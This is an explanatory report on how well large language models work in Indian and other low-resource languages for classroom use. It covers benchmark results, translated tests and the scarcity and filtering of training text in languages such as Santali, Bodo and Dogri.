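# Large Language Models in Low-Resource and Multilingual Classrooms: Language Coverage, Localised Datasets and the Reliability of Generated Teaching Content

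## What do "language coverage" and "low-resource" mean in a classroom?

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. By adding one predicted piece after another, it can write a page, translate a letter or answer a question. Teachers use LLMs to draft lesson plans, test questions and explanations. LLMs generally do this better in English than in Kannada, Nepali or Santali, largely because they had far less text to learn from in those languages. The problem is acute in India, which has many school languages, and Nepal and much of Africa share it. Researchers and companies discuss it in terms of "language coverage" and "low-resource languages", but they use both terms loosely enough to mislead a school choosing a tool.

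### How a model comes to know a language

Most of a model's knowledge of a language comes from pretraining, in which it is trained on a pretraining corpus, a huge body of text mainly from the web. The model predicts the next token (a unit of text, often part of a word), compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely next time. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of one public corpus, FineWeb2, at about 3 trillion words in around 1,800 languages, not counting English. The text also has to be clean, and *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper that introduced the corpus, describes adapting filters to so many languages as a large part of the difficulty.

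After pretraining, the maker or anyone else with access to the model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes Indian models that were pretrained from scratch and others that were fine-tuned from existing models. The startup Sarvam pretrained its Sarvam 1 model on ten Indian languages, and good text was so scarce that it used machine-generated text to build the corpus. The developers of Airavata took the cheaper option of fine-tuning Llama, which Meta had already pretrained, on a collection of instructions. This kind of fine-tuning relies on the knowledge of the language that the model already has.

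Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds reference text to a request and leaves the model itself unchanged. When a teacher asks for a lesson on evaporation, a search program first finds the relevant passages, say in the state's Class 6 science textbook, and the model uses them to write the lesson. This can supply the right facts and the textbook's own terms, but a model that writes poor Santali will probably still do so even when its facts are correct.

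Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. For one benchmark, IndicParam, Maheshwari and colleagues collected 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 Indian languages from the 2012–2018 papers of a national examination for university teaching posts and PhD admission. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. The score measures how well a model does the kind of task in the test, and an exam for prospective lecturers is quite different from a lesson for nine-year-olds.

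### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech that can be used to train models, however many people speak it. Not all researchers define the term this way. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found definitions based on politics and money, the availability of speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has in its own language technology. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but "data" meant raw text in some papers and text labelled by hand for a particular task in others. Raw text matters first for an LLM because pretraining uses it.

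Maithili has many speakers but little online text. The Office of the Registrar General, India's *Census of India 2011* (2018) records 13.6 million speakers in India, and more live in Nepal. Both countries recognise the language in their constitutions. Yet Maheshwari and colleagues found only 14.0 million words of Maithili in FineWeb2, or about one word per speaker. The same corpus has roughly 85 words per speaker for Nepali and one word for every ten speakers for Santali. It also has more text in Sanskrit than in Maithili, although fewer than 25,000 Indians named Sanskrit as their mother tongue in 2011. *MaiBERT* (2025), a project to train a small language model for Maithili, began from the finding that the language had no large pretrained model, standard dataset or open-source tool of its own.

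The label is also relative. Maheshwari and colleagues class Nepali as low-resource, but the benchmark *IndicGenBench* (2024) classes it as "medium" in a ranking of 29 languages of the region by the amount of web text available. Both put Maithili in their bottom group. "Low-resource" in a product description is therefore not much use until the company says how it defines the term, and a word count would be more useful still.

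### Listed, understood, written

Language coverage is the set of languages in which a model works well enough for a stated task. People often leave out the task, and then the phrase can mean any of three different things.

In its weakest sense, language coverage means that a model's maker lists the language as supported. Vaidya and colleagues went through company announcements, technical reports and model descriptions, and could identify only 28 of more than 400 LLMs as usable in Indian languages. A model could qualify if its maker claimed to have trained it on a corpus that included some Indian-language text. Companies that chose an Indian language usually chose Hindi, which was the only one among the eight languages that Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supported. A model's ability can also fall well short of what a long language list suggests. The Qwen3 models were trained on text in 119 languages,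 but the version with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 30.8% on IndicParam, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. That is a small model from 2025, so its score doesn't indicate how well the largest models of late 2026 perform.

A stronger claim is that the model understands the language. Researchers test this by having a model sort texts by topic, decide whether one sentence follows from another, or pick the right answer to a question. IndicParam tests understanding only in part. A model has to read the questions in the language being tested, but Maheshwari and colleagues class about 10% of the Maithili questions as tests of language understanding and the rest as tests of factual knowledge. A model could answer them all correctly without writing a sentence of Maithili. Understanding alone is still useful to a teacher, who could type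 a request in Maithili and read the reply in Hindi.

Most schools would want a model that can write teaching material in the language. The material needs grammatical sentences, the terms used in the pupils' textbook, and wording that a child of the right age can follow. Existing tests of writing do not fully measure this ability. IndicGenBench tests summarising, translating and answering questions, using items that professional translators produced from English originals. Most Indian-language test sets are also translated, which Vaidya and colleagues regard as a serious limitation because a model may do well on translated items and badly on tasks that need social and cultural understanding. Writing a lesson that explains fractions through the local market is such a task. A teacher in Odisha would therefore still need to check a model's lessons, even if the model had a good published score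 for writing in Odia.

### India's languages and its schools

India's 2011 census recorded whatever mother tongue each person named, which produced 19,569 different names. The Office of the Registrar General, India reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues, set aside another 1,474 names that it could not classify, and identified 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each. Of these, 22 are scheduled languages, which means they are listed in the Eighth Schedule of the constitution, and 96.71% of Indians have one of them as their mother tongue.

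That percentage understates the country's linguistic variety, because the census groups many mother tongues under a larger language. Of the 528 million people in the Hindi total, 322 million named Hindi and 206 million named something else, including 50.6 million who named Bhojpuri. A model that works well in Hindi may not work well in Bhojpuri. Vaidya and colleagues found that Bhojpuri had 0.014% of all Wikipedia articles, against 0.256% for Hindi. *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025), on building speech recognition for rural Bhojpuri-speaking women, found so little suitable text online that it used generated sentences put through Google Translate.

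Schools teach in far fewer languages than families speak. The medium of instruction is the language in which a school teaches and examines its subjects. In March 2022, NCERT, India's national curriculum council, tested about 86,000 Grade 3 pupils in 20 languages. The Ministry of Education listed them in an answer to Parliament, and the news site BOOM reports that states and union territories use them as a medium of instruction. Sixteen are scheduled languages, and the rest are English, Garo, Khasi and Mizo. The list omits Maithili and Santali, which are also scheduled languages. The school system that uses these languages had 246.9 million pupils in 2024-25, according to Careers360's *UDISE+ 2024-25*, and more than 10 million teachers, according to the Ministry of Education (2025).

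The *National Education Policy 2020* (2020) from India's Ministry of Education makes the "home language/mother tongue/local language/regional language" the medium of instruction, wherever possible, until at least Grade 5 and preferably until Grade 8 and beyond. Children are to learn three languages, which states, regions and pupils choose, and at least two must be native to India. The ministry also promised good textbooks in home languages, including for science, and bilingual science and mathematics textbooks in the home language and English.

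The slashes in that clause make its terms alternatives, so a regional language satisfies it, and a school in Odisha that teaches Santali-speaking children in Odia is arguably within the policy. For such children, the ministry added that where no textbook exists in the home language, teachers and pupils should still talk in it wherever possible, and teachers should use bilingual materials. Tata Trusts' *Language and the question of equity* criticises both the central and state governments for not backing the recommendations with clear guidance or provision. According to Careers360's summary, UNESCO's 2025 report on Indian education lists limited textbooks and the thin presence of tribal languages on digital platforms among the obstacles. An AI tool looks like an attractive way to write the missing materials, but the shortage of text that creates the demand also weakens the tool.

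A girl in Class 4 in Odisha might speak Santali at home, a language its speakers write in the Ol Chiki script. Her mathematics book is in Odia, which belongs to another language family and has a different script. She also has English lessons, in a third script, and may add Hindi in a few years. Her teacher may switch into Santali to explain a hard word, which linguists call code-mixing, or may not know any Santali. Her parents may be unable to help with homework, a difficulty that UNICEF's *What Happens When Classrooms Speak Your Language?* describes among families whose home language is not Odia. A tool that works well only in Odia would help her with the mathematics book, but not with English lessons or with explanations in Santali.

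The number of children in her position is uncertain. Tata Trusts (2026), citing NCERT, reports that nearly 44% of children meet a different language at school. Open magazine's *India's Learning Crisis* gives nearly 30% for what appears to be the same measure. *Language and the question of equity* estimates that one in four primary pupils suffers a moderate to severe disadvantage, which is a narrower measure and could be true alongside either figure. Better numbers require school-by-school surveys such as *Language Mapping of Schools in Chhattisgarh*, by Samagra Shiksha Chhattisgarh, the state's school programme, and SCERT, its education research council. That survey covered 412,973 Class 1 children at 29,755 primary schools and recorded how well their teachers knew both the home and school languages.

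### What teachers ask for, and how much local language it takes

Teachers use these tools to write lesson plans, questions and explanations, to translate, and to mark work. How well the model must write in the local language depends mostly on who will read the result.

A lesson plan is for the teacher, so one who reads English or Odia comfortably can use a plan in that language and teach from it in Santali. Some clumsy phrasing matters little if the sequence of activities is sound. The model has to write well in the local language if that is the only language the teacher reads well, or if the plan includes text to put on the board. Marking mainly requires the model to interpret what a child meant, despite misspellings and dialect words. If the teacher also wants written comments for the child, the model has to write the language as well as read it.

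Test questions are short, but one ambiguous verb can make a wrong answer right. Translation consists entirely of writing in the target language, but a bilingual reader can check the result line by line against the original, if the school can find someone with the time. In *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language*, Buddha Chandrasekhar (2026), who runs the state-owned translation company Anuvadini, says the company has already translated more than 700 NCERT textbooks into regional languages within three months. The article is an opinion piece by an interested party and gives no error rate.

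Explanations for pupils depend most on the model's command of the language. The child reads or hears the model's own words, often has no second language to fall back on, and cannot tell a wrong term from a right one. There may also be no source text to check the explanation against. If the teacher's grasp of the home language is weak, a fluently worded mistake can go unnoticed.

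## How much worse do models perform in Indian and other low-resource languages?

The gap with English depends heavily on the language and the model. On multiple-choice questions in Hindi, a strong model from 2025 scores within a few percentage points of its English result, while a weaker one can score more than ten points lower than in English. In Bodo, a scheduled language of Assam, GPT-5 answered 31.6% of exam questions correctly, when guessing would have given about 25%. Most of India's school languages fall somewhere between Hindi and Bodo, and there is less evidence about them than the published scores suggest.

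Researchers can measure the gap between a model's performance in English and in a language such as Gujarati only by asking the same questions in both. If the questions differ, a low score in Gujarati may just mean that the Gujarati questions were harder. But researchers usually have to translate the questions from English, and then a low score may mean that the translation was bad.

### Hindi against English

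India's large entrance exams avoid much of this problem, because candidates can sit them in English or Hindi. *IndicEval* (Bharti, Azad and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions from the civil service exam (UPSC) and the entrance exams for engineering (JEE) and medicine (NEET). It keeps the original wording in each language, with 757 questions in English and 752 in Hindi. It reports scores for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which were already about a year old or older. In one condition, the model was given only the question. In another, it was also asked to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

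The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over six exam subjects, weighted equally, calculated from the scores of Bharti and colleagues.

| Model and method | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, question only | 76.1 | 68.4 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 84.6 | 82.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, question only | 71.0 | 58.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 73.4 | 68.5 | 4.8 |

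Step-by-step reasoning cut the gap by more than half for both models. Many newer models reason this way by default, so a teacher who uses one in Hindi probably sees a smaller gap than the question-only figures suggest. The choice of model could also matter more than the language, since with step-by-step reasoning, Gemini did better in Hindi than Llama did in English.

The gap between English and Hindi varies widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini scored 70% in English and 44% in Hindi on NEET chemistry, but on NEET biology it scored 78% in English and 86% in Hindi. Some of this variation is probably noise. The NEET physics set has only 42 questions, so each one is worth more than two percentage points.

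A different kind of test gives a similar result for Hindi. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and it has been professionally translated into 14 languages. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page listed the results of five Claude models as percentages of their English scores. The highest figures were 96.7% for Hindi and 95.2% for Bengali, while the weakest model scored 80.1% and 72.9%.

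Small models do much worse than large ones, which matters to a school that wants to run a model on its own computer because its internet connection is poor. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 1,319 school mathematics problems in Hindi. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 96.3% at its highest reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters solved 27.0%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion solved 40.1%.

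### Odia, Gujarati and the other middle languages

Vaidya and colleagues reviewed fourteen studies, which mostly covered the twelve most widely spoken Indian languages, and sorted those languages into three groups by how well models handled them at the start of 2025. They rated performance high in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu; medium in Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Assamese; and low in Odia and Punjabi. These ratings only compare Indian languages with one another, and the review found that models performed significantly worse in all of them than in English.

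Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, tested more recent models on material close to what schools teach. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write short factual questions about India from school textbooks, exam-preparation books and reference works. The same model then checked the questions, and three people reviewed the ones that passed. They rejected 20–25% of these, which is a warning to teachers who use a model to write quizzes from textbooks. The final set has 3,471 English questions in nine subjects, including history, geography, science and law, with answers of one to five words. GPT-5.4 Mini translated the set into 19 Indian languages.

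Jain and colleagues compared six models in English and scored the answers in three ways: whether an LLM judge (a model that marks other models' answers) rated the answer as having the same meaning as the correct one, whether it contained the exact correct phrase, and whether it contained the same words in any order. With the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.9%, though it had also written the questions. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 62.2%, GPT-5.4 Mini 60.1%, the Indian model Sarvam 30B 48.7%, Gemma 2 9B 41.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 35.4%. Exact matching lowered every score by 17 to 25 points but left the order almost unchanged. Scores fell most where the answer was an Indian word with several accepted spellings in English letters.

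The comparison between languages is much smaller, covering two models and nine Indian languages, and it uses only the LLM judge. Gemma 4 31B scored higher in Hindi (66.9%) than in English (62.2%), and a little lower in Marathi (60.7%) and Gujarati (58.1%). Sarvam 30B, which its maker trained specially on Indian languages, fell from 48.7% in English to 40.7% in Gujarati, 38.6% in Hindi and 35.0% in Marathi. In science, it fell from 64.6% in English to 45.8% in Hindi. So although the models are of similar nominal size, Gemma did better in Hindi than in English while Sarvam did worse, and Gemma's score in Gujarati was still higher than Sarvam's in English. Sarvam's special training was evidently not enough to put it ahead, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show why.

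Gemma's better result in Hindi may partly reflect bias in the judge, Gemma 3 12B, which is an older model from the same family. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare its judgements with human ones.

Some of the other language scores need more caution. Gemma's reported score in Assamese is 4.7 to 5.8 points higher than in Tamil in all nine subjects. Real test results are seldom so regular, and for Sarvam the same difference ranges from 1.4 to 10.7 points. Some percentages also don't fit the stated number of questions. For example, no whole number of correct answers out of 153 gives Gemma's 69.1% for commercial studies in Odia, though its figures for English, Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati do fit. Perhaps the number of marked answers varied between languages. Gemma's overall Odia score of 61.2%, only a point below English, is therefore weak evidence that the model handles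 Odia almost as well.

A government benchmark covers more languages, but its trial used too few questions to rank them. For *Inspect India Evals*, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026) translated MMLU questions into 15 Indian languages and tested five open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on about five questions per language. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati, and the five models' scores in Kannada ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that answers three of five questions correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The ministry describes the numbers as indicative and recommends at least 50 questions per task.

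Averaging across the languages gives slightly more information about the models. The averages range from 26.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons at length before answering. This is consistent with IndicEval, where step-by-step reasoning helped. However, some of DeepSeek's scores, such as 66.7% in Assamese, are impossible with five marked answers, so its average may leave out answers that the scoring program failed to read.

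This research provides little evidence on how well models perform in Kannada, which had almost 44 million speakers in the 2011 census. Jain and colleagues translated their questions into Kannada but published no scores for it, and the ministry's trial is too small to draw conclusions from. That leaves the "medium" rating from January 2025, which covers models that schools have largely stopped using or soon will.

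### Santali, Bodo and Dogri

The best evidence for the smallest languages is IndicParam, a set of university-level exam questions that Maheshwari and colleagues collected. Examiners wrote separate papers for each language, so the questions have no errors from English translation. The researchers asked 19 models to answer them without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5, from August 2025, had the highest average score at 45.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 42.7%.

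The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, along with the speaker numbers that Maheshwari and colleagues use. These scores don't show how far each language is behind English, because the set has no English or Hindi papers for comparison. The ranking of languages is also uncertain, since one language's papers may be harder than another's.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-5 |
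|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | 3.1 | 31.9 | 54.8 |
| Odia | 42.6 | 28.8 | 48.7 |
| Marathi | 99.1 | 27.9 | 48.4 |
| Dogri | 2.8 | 32.1 | 45.7 |
| Rajasthani | 25.8 | 28.6 | 44.6 |
| Maithili | 14.3 | 28.8 | 43.4 |
| Nepali | 19.4 | 27.1 | 43.4 |
| Santali | 7.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |
| Gujarati | 60.3 | 29.5 | 40.0 |
| Konkani | 2.6 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| Bodo | 1.5 | 28.3 | 31.6 |

Comparing the two models on the same papers avoids some of the uncertainty about difficulty. GPT-5 beat the small model by 23 points in Sanskrit and about 20 in Odia and Marathi, but by only 7 in Santali and 3 in Bodo. The best model in both Santali and Bodo was DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 41.5% and 36.4%. Switching to a better model would therefore not have helped a school that uses Bodo much in 2025.

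Maheshwari and colleagues divide the languages by amount of web text into "low-resource" (Nepali, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia) and "extremely low-resource" (the rest). They describe a gap of more than two points between the groups for most leading models, but their averages for GPT-5 are 44.9% for the low-resource group and 45.1% for the extremely low-resource one. Sanskrit raises the second average, as does a separate set of questions in mixed Sanskrit and English, on which GPT-5 scored 64.6%. Without these two sets, GPT-5 averages about 41% in the extremely low-resource languages and 45% in the low-resource ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference is about two points.

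Maheshwari and colleagues write that models do substantially worse on IndicParam's language questions than on its factual ones, but their averages show the strongest models doing better on language. GPT-5 scored 52.5% on language and 45.8% on facts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 49.8% and 43.5%. The language averages are uncertain, since Gujarati has only about six such questions. Still, a teacher who asks for a lesson on a regional poet should probably worry as much about the facts as about the grammar.

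### Speakers and scores

The tests support a rough ordering into three tiers. Hindi is in the top tier, and Bengali is close to it on Anthropic's figures. Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu were also in the top tier in the 2025 review, but the newer evidence for them is patchy. The middle tier contains Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Assamese, Odia, Punjabi and Nepali, whose scores are too inconsistent to rank. The bottom tier contains Santali, Bodo and Konkani. Dogri, Maithili and Rajasthani also have very little web text, but models did somewhat better in them than in those three.

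This order only loosely follows the number of speakers. Dogri has fewer than 3 million speakers and Gujarati about 60 million, yet GPT-5 scored almost six points higher on the Dogri papers. Question type does not seem to explain the gap, because only 22% of the Dogri questions are plain multiple choice, compared with a third of the Gujarati ones. The rest ask candidates to match lists, order events and so on. Dogri's similarity to Hindi is a more likely reason, because a model can apply some of what it learned from Hindi (cross-lingual transfer). Santali and Bodo belong to different language families from Hindi. Sharing a script with Hindi is evidently not enough, since the Bodo papers also use Devanagari and have the lowest scores.

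Sanskrit is the most extreme exception. Very few people speak it at home, but GPT-5 did better in it than in any other language in the set. Odia has long ranked lower than its number of speakers would suggest. Vaidya and colleagues rated it below Assamese, although Odia has more than twice as many speakers in India. GPT-5's 48.7% on the Odia papers suggests that its ranking may have risen since, but those papers may also have been easier.

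Even languages in the 2025 review's top group can rank near the bottom on other tests. Urdu, Odia and Manipuri were the three weakest languages in the first version of IndicQuest, in 2024. Tamil, which has 69 million speakers in India, had the lowest score of the nine Indian languages for both models in the 2026 version. Schools should therefore expect a language's rank to change with the test and the models used.

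### African languages, and whether the gap has narrowed

The translated MMLU uses the same questions in every language, which allows a direct comparison between Indian and African languages. In Anthropic's published results, the best Claude model scored about 97% of its English score in Hindi, 89.5% in Swahili and 78.9% in Yoruba, even though Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria.

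The gap has been shrinking. The weakest Claude model in the same table scored 46.1% of its English result in Yoruba and 64.7% in Swahili. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an even larger change. Accuracy on simple science questions in Hausa rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o. Guessing would score well above 6.1%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must often have failed to give a usable answer. On a Yoruba test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score rose from 28.3% to 51.1%. GPT-4o still did worse in these languages than in English.

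There is reasonable evidence that the gap has narrowed for Hindi, Bengali, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. For Santali, Bodo and Dogri, the IndicParam scores only cover models up to 2025, and there is no comparable earlier measurement to show a trend. The largest models of late 2026 are much more capable in general and may well do better in these languages, but GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than a small model in Bodo, so improvement shouldn't be assumed.

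Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still cautions that quality varies by language. The company tests its new models on GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, and on MILU, which has about 79,000 questions from Indian exams in 11 languages. Neither test includes Santali, Bodo or Dogri, so a Santali-speaking teacher in Jharkhand can't use the scores to judge how well a model works in Santali.

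### What translated tests can and cannot measure

Translation errors can make a model look worse at Hindi mathematics than it is. Kamath and colleagues translated a set of English problems into Hindi with Google's translation service, then had people check each one against the original. The checkers flagged about 10% of the translations as inaccurate. Comparisons such as "10 less than half the age of" are a particular risk because a small change in wording can change the calculation. If nobody had corrected the flagged problems, a model with perfect Hindi and arithmetic could have lost up to ten points, more than the gap between English and Hindi for Gemini 2.0 Flash in IndicEval's question-only condition.

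Hindi is also one of the easier Indian languages for translation software, so error rates in Konkani or Dogri are probably higher. Jain and colleagues settled on GPT-5.4 Mini for translation after finding that Google's services handled legal and political terms inconsistently. They translated questions and answers in separate batches so that the model could not connect the two. This kept hints out of the questions, but the model may have translated the same term differently in a question and its answer. They warn that translation errors may have affected the scores, especially in low-resource languages.

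Translated tests can also overstate a model's ability. Translated questions often keep English phrasing and assume English-language knowledge, so a model trained mostly on English may answer them more accurately than questions written by a native speaker. Kamath and colleagues argue that such tests often measure how well a model understands translated English. The ministry's questions include high-school European history, which few pupils in Odisha will need.

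The alternative is to have people write new questions in each language, as OpenAI did for IndQA in November 2025. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches IndQA*, 261 Indian experts produced 2,278 questions on subjects from law to food and everyday life. The test covers 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It tests local knowledge better than a translated MMLU, but like IndicParam it is poorly suited to comparing languages, because the questions differ from one language to another. IndQA also leaves out Santali, Bodo, Dogri and Maithili.

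None of these designs tests whether a model can write a lesson. Most of the scores come from multiple-choice questions with four options, and IndicQuest limits answers to five words. Even a low score can mislead, because a model might fail an exam on Dogri literature but still write a clear paragraph in Dogri about evaporation.

One of the Hindi tests does require longer writing. Annotators working with Kamath and colleagues spent ten weeks writing 848 prompts on Indian themes, each with instructions that a program can check. In one, the model must give an opinion on reforming India's education system and use the letter श at least six times. GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 76.8%, well below its 96.3% in mathematics. The two scores are not on the same scale, but they show that a model can solve nearly all the Hindi mathematics problems it is given and still often fail to follow a plain instruction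 about how to write. The program checks only whether the model followed the instruction, so someone who teaches in Hindi would still have to judge whether a ten-year-old could understand the result.

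## How does a shortage of training text weaken a model in a language?

A model trained on less text in a language encounters fewer of its words, has fewer examples of each and learns fewer facts. Text in related languages can partly make up for the shortage. That is probably why GPT-5 did much better in Dogri than in Bodo, even though FineWeb2 has only about 600,000 words of Dogri and slightly more of Bodo.

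### How much text there is

Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by a non-profit organisation. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 English made up 42.8% of the archive, Hindi 0.20% and Telugu 0.02%. English had more than 200 times as many pages as Hindi and about 2,000 times as many as Telugu. Vaidya and colleagues give the same shares for Hindi and Telugu to two decimal places, and the ten Indian languages they list total 0.47%.

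The shares seem to have changed little since then. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of Common Crawl's table for August 2026, lists Gujarati at 0.0127%, compared with 0.0113% in the older list. Amharic, which has about 35 million native speakers in Ethiopia, is at 0.0046%, and Kashmiri's share rounds to zero.

These percentages count pages, not words, so a two-line notice counts as much as a long essay. Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2 to identify the main language of each HTML page. CLD2 can identify 160 languages, and a page in any other language gets the wrong label or none.

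The crawl is also only a sample of the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that Hindi makes up 3.77% of all web pages and English 20.08%. If that is even roughly right, Common Crawl misses most of the Hindi web. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit sites for it to crawl.

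Model makers can change the mix of languages in the data before training. According to Vaidya and colleagues, Indian languages make up 7.72% of multilingual C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl. Rebalancing gives a language a larger share of the model's training, but it can't add text that the crawl lacks.

In the FineWeb2 corpus, Maheshwari and colleagues found 1,541.2 million words of Marathi for 99.1 million speakers, or about 15.6 words per speaker. Santali had 0.8 million words for 7.7 million speakers, or about 0.1 per speaker. These ratios show how poorly the web serves each community, but a model's training depends on the total amount of text, which is about 1,900 times larger for Marathi than for Santali.

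*Indic LLM Suite* (Khan and Khapra, 2024) describes Sangraha, a corpus of 251 billion tokens covering all 22 of India's scheduled languages. *BhashaKritika* (2025) contrasts this with the 5 to 15 trillion tokens generally available for English. Sangraha's total also overstates how much Indians have written, because 163 billion of its tokens come from machine translation. The developers translated English Wikimedia text into 14 languages, then made a second copy of the translations in Roman letters.

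The table compares the Common Crawl shares listed by Vaidya and colleagues with the Sangraha counts. "Verified" text comes from human-checked websites, scanned documents and speech transcripts.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Verified tokens in Sangraha (millions) | Machine-made share of Sangraha text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.1967 | 12,617 | 28 |
| Bengali | 0.1075 | 10,604 | 46 |
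| Tamil | 0.0439 | 3,985 | 68 |
| Telugu | 0.0181 | 3,707 | 73 |
| Kannada | 0.0145 | 1,778 | 85 |
| Gujarati | 0.0113 | 3,648 | 75 |
| Assamese | 0.0023 | 292 | 97 |
| Bodo | not listed | 1.5 | 0 |
| Santali | not listed | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dogri | not listed | 0.06 | 0 |

Combining corpora helps less than their sizes suggest, because many contain the same pages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built for Tamil, reports that 58% of the Tamil text in C4 also appears, exactly or nearly, in another corpus, CulturaX. When the developers sampled sentences from a third corpus, CC-100, they already had 79% of the sample from larger crawls.

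### Why so little of it is online

Educated Indians do much of their writing in English. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, trace this to colonial history and the continued use of English in education and the media. The effect is strongest in technical subjects. *On the First Computer Science Research Paper in an Indian Language* (2026) reports no known earlier modern computer science work originally written in an Indian language, although ten of India's languages have more than 50 million speakers. A model's training text may include thousands of English explanations of how a computer sorts a list but very few in Telugu.

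Official use probably also affects how much text a language has. Nepali has more text in FineWeb2 than Marathi, although it has about a fifth as many speakers by Maheshwari and colleagues' figures. It is Nepal's national language, so the country's government, press and schools all produce text in it. Santali and Bodo are not the national language of any country, and state offices mostly work in larger languages.

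Much of what people have written is on paper or in scanned files. Khan and Khapra describe government reports, textbooks, religious works and literature that exist mainly as PDFs. A scanned page is an image, so a model can learn from its text only after optical character recognition (OCR) converts it to text. Khan and Khapra's team ran OCR on documents from the Internet Archive and government sources and obtained about 14.5 billion tokens, nearly a quarter of Sangraha's verified text. Even recent official documents can need OCR, since some of the national exam papers that Maheshwari and colleagues downloaded for IndicParam had no selectable text.

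Old fonts also hide text from crawlers. Before the spread of Unicode, which gives each character of every script its own number, many Hindi typists used fonts such as Kruti Dev, which display Hindi letters in place of English ones. A file typed this way looks like Hindi on a computer that has the font, but a crawler reads the stored characters, which are a meaningless string of English letters and punctuation. The file is easy to convert once someone has identified the font.

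In some languages, the small amount of available text is also split among several scripts. Santali speakers write in Ol Chiki, but also in Bengali, Odia, Devanagari and Roman letters. A word's spellings in two scripts have no characters in common, so the model has to learn each one separately. Larger languages have a milder version of this problem. Khan and Khapra report that people often use Roman letters in informal messages.

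Many people use their language mainly for speaking. Khan and Khapra note that recordings preserve dialect and slang that rarely appear in books or on websites. They transcribed about 80,000 hours of Hindi video, but all their speech sources, including subtitles and song lyrics, totalled only 1.2 billion tokens. Even this source of text is largely unavailable for languages without good speech recognition.

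### What detection and filtering remove

Corpus builders discard much of the text they find. Fatimah and colleagues built GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus with about 90 billion tokens. They blocked unwanted websites, extracted the text from each page, and kept a page only if two language detectors in turn were at least 69% confident that it was Hindi. They then used rules to remove pages with too much repetition, strange word lengths, missing punctuation or too few common words. Finally, they removed near-duplicates and scored the remaining text for educational quality and toxicity.

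Language detection is the step most likely to go wrong for a small language. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, to label web text in languages they knew, and collected 373,230 lines in 109 languages. They then tested eight detectors using the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to it. GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, averaged 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only the languages it covers in each set. CLD2, which produces Common Crawl's language percentages, averaged 79.3 on the web text in the 68 languages it covers, and 49.5 when the languages it can't recognise count as zero.

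For many small languages, religious text is almost the only material available to train a language detector. This is why GlotLID, one such detector, scores well on Bible verses. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite the FineWeb2 project's finding that GlotLID tends to favour religious text when it sorts web pages. A page of scripture in such a language is therefore more likely to end up in the training corpus than a farmer's post about fertiliser.

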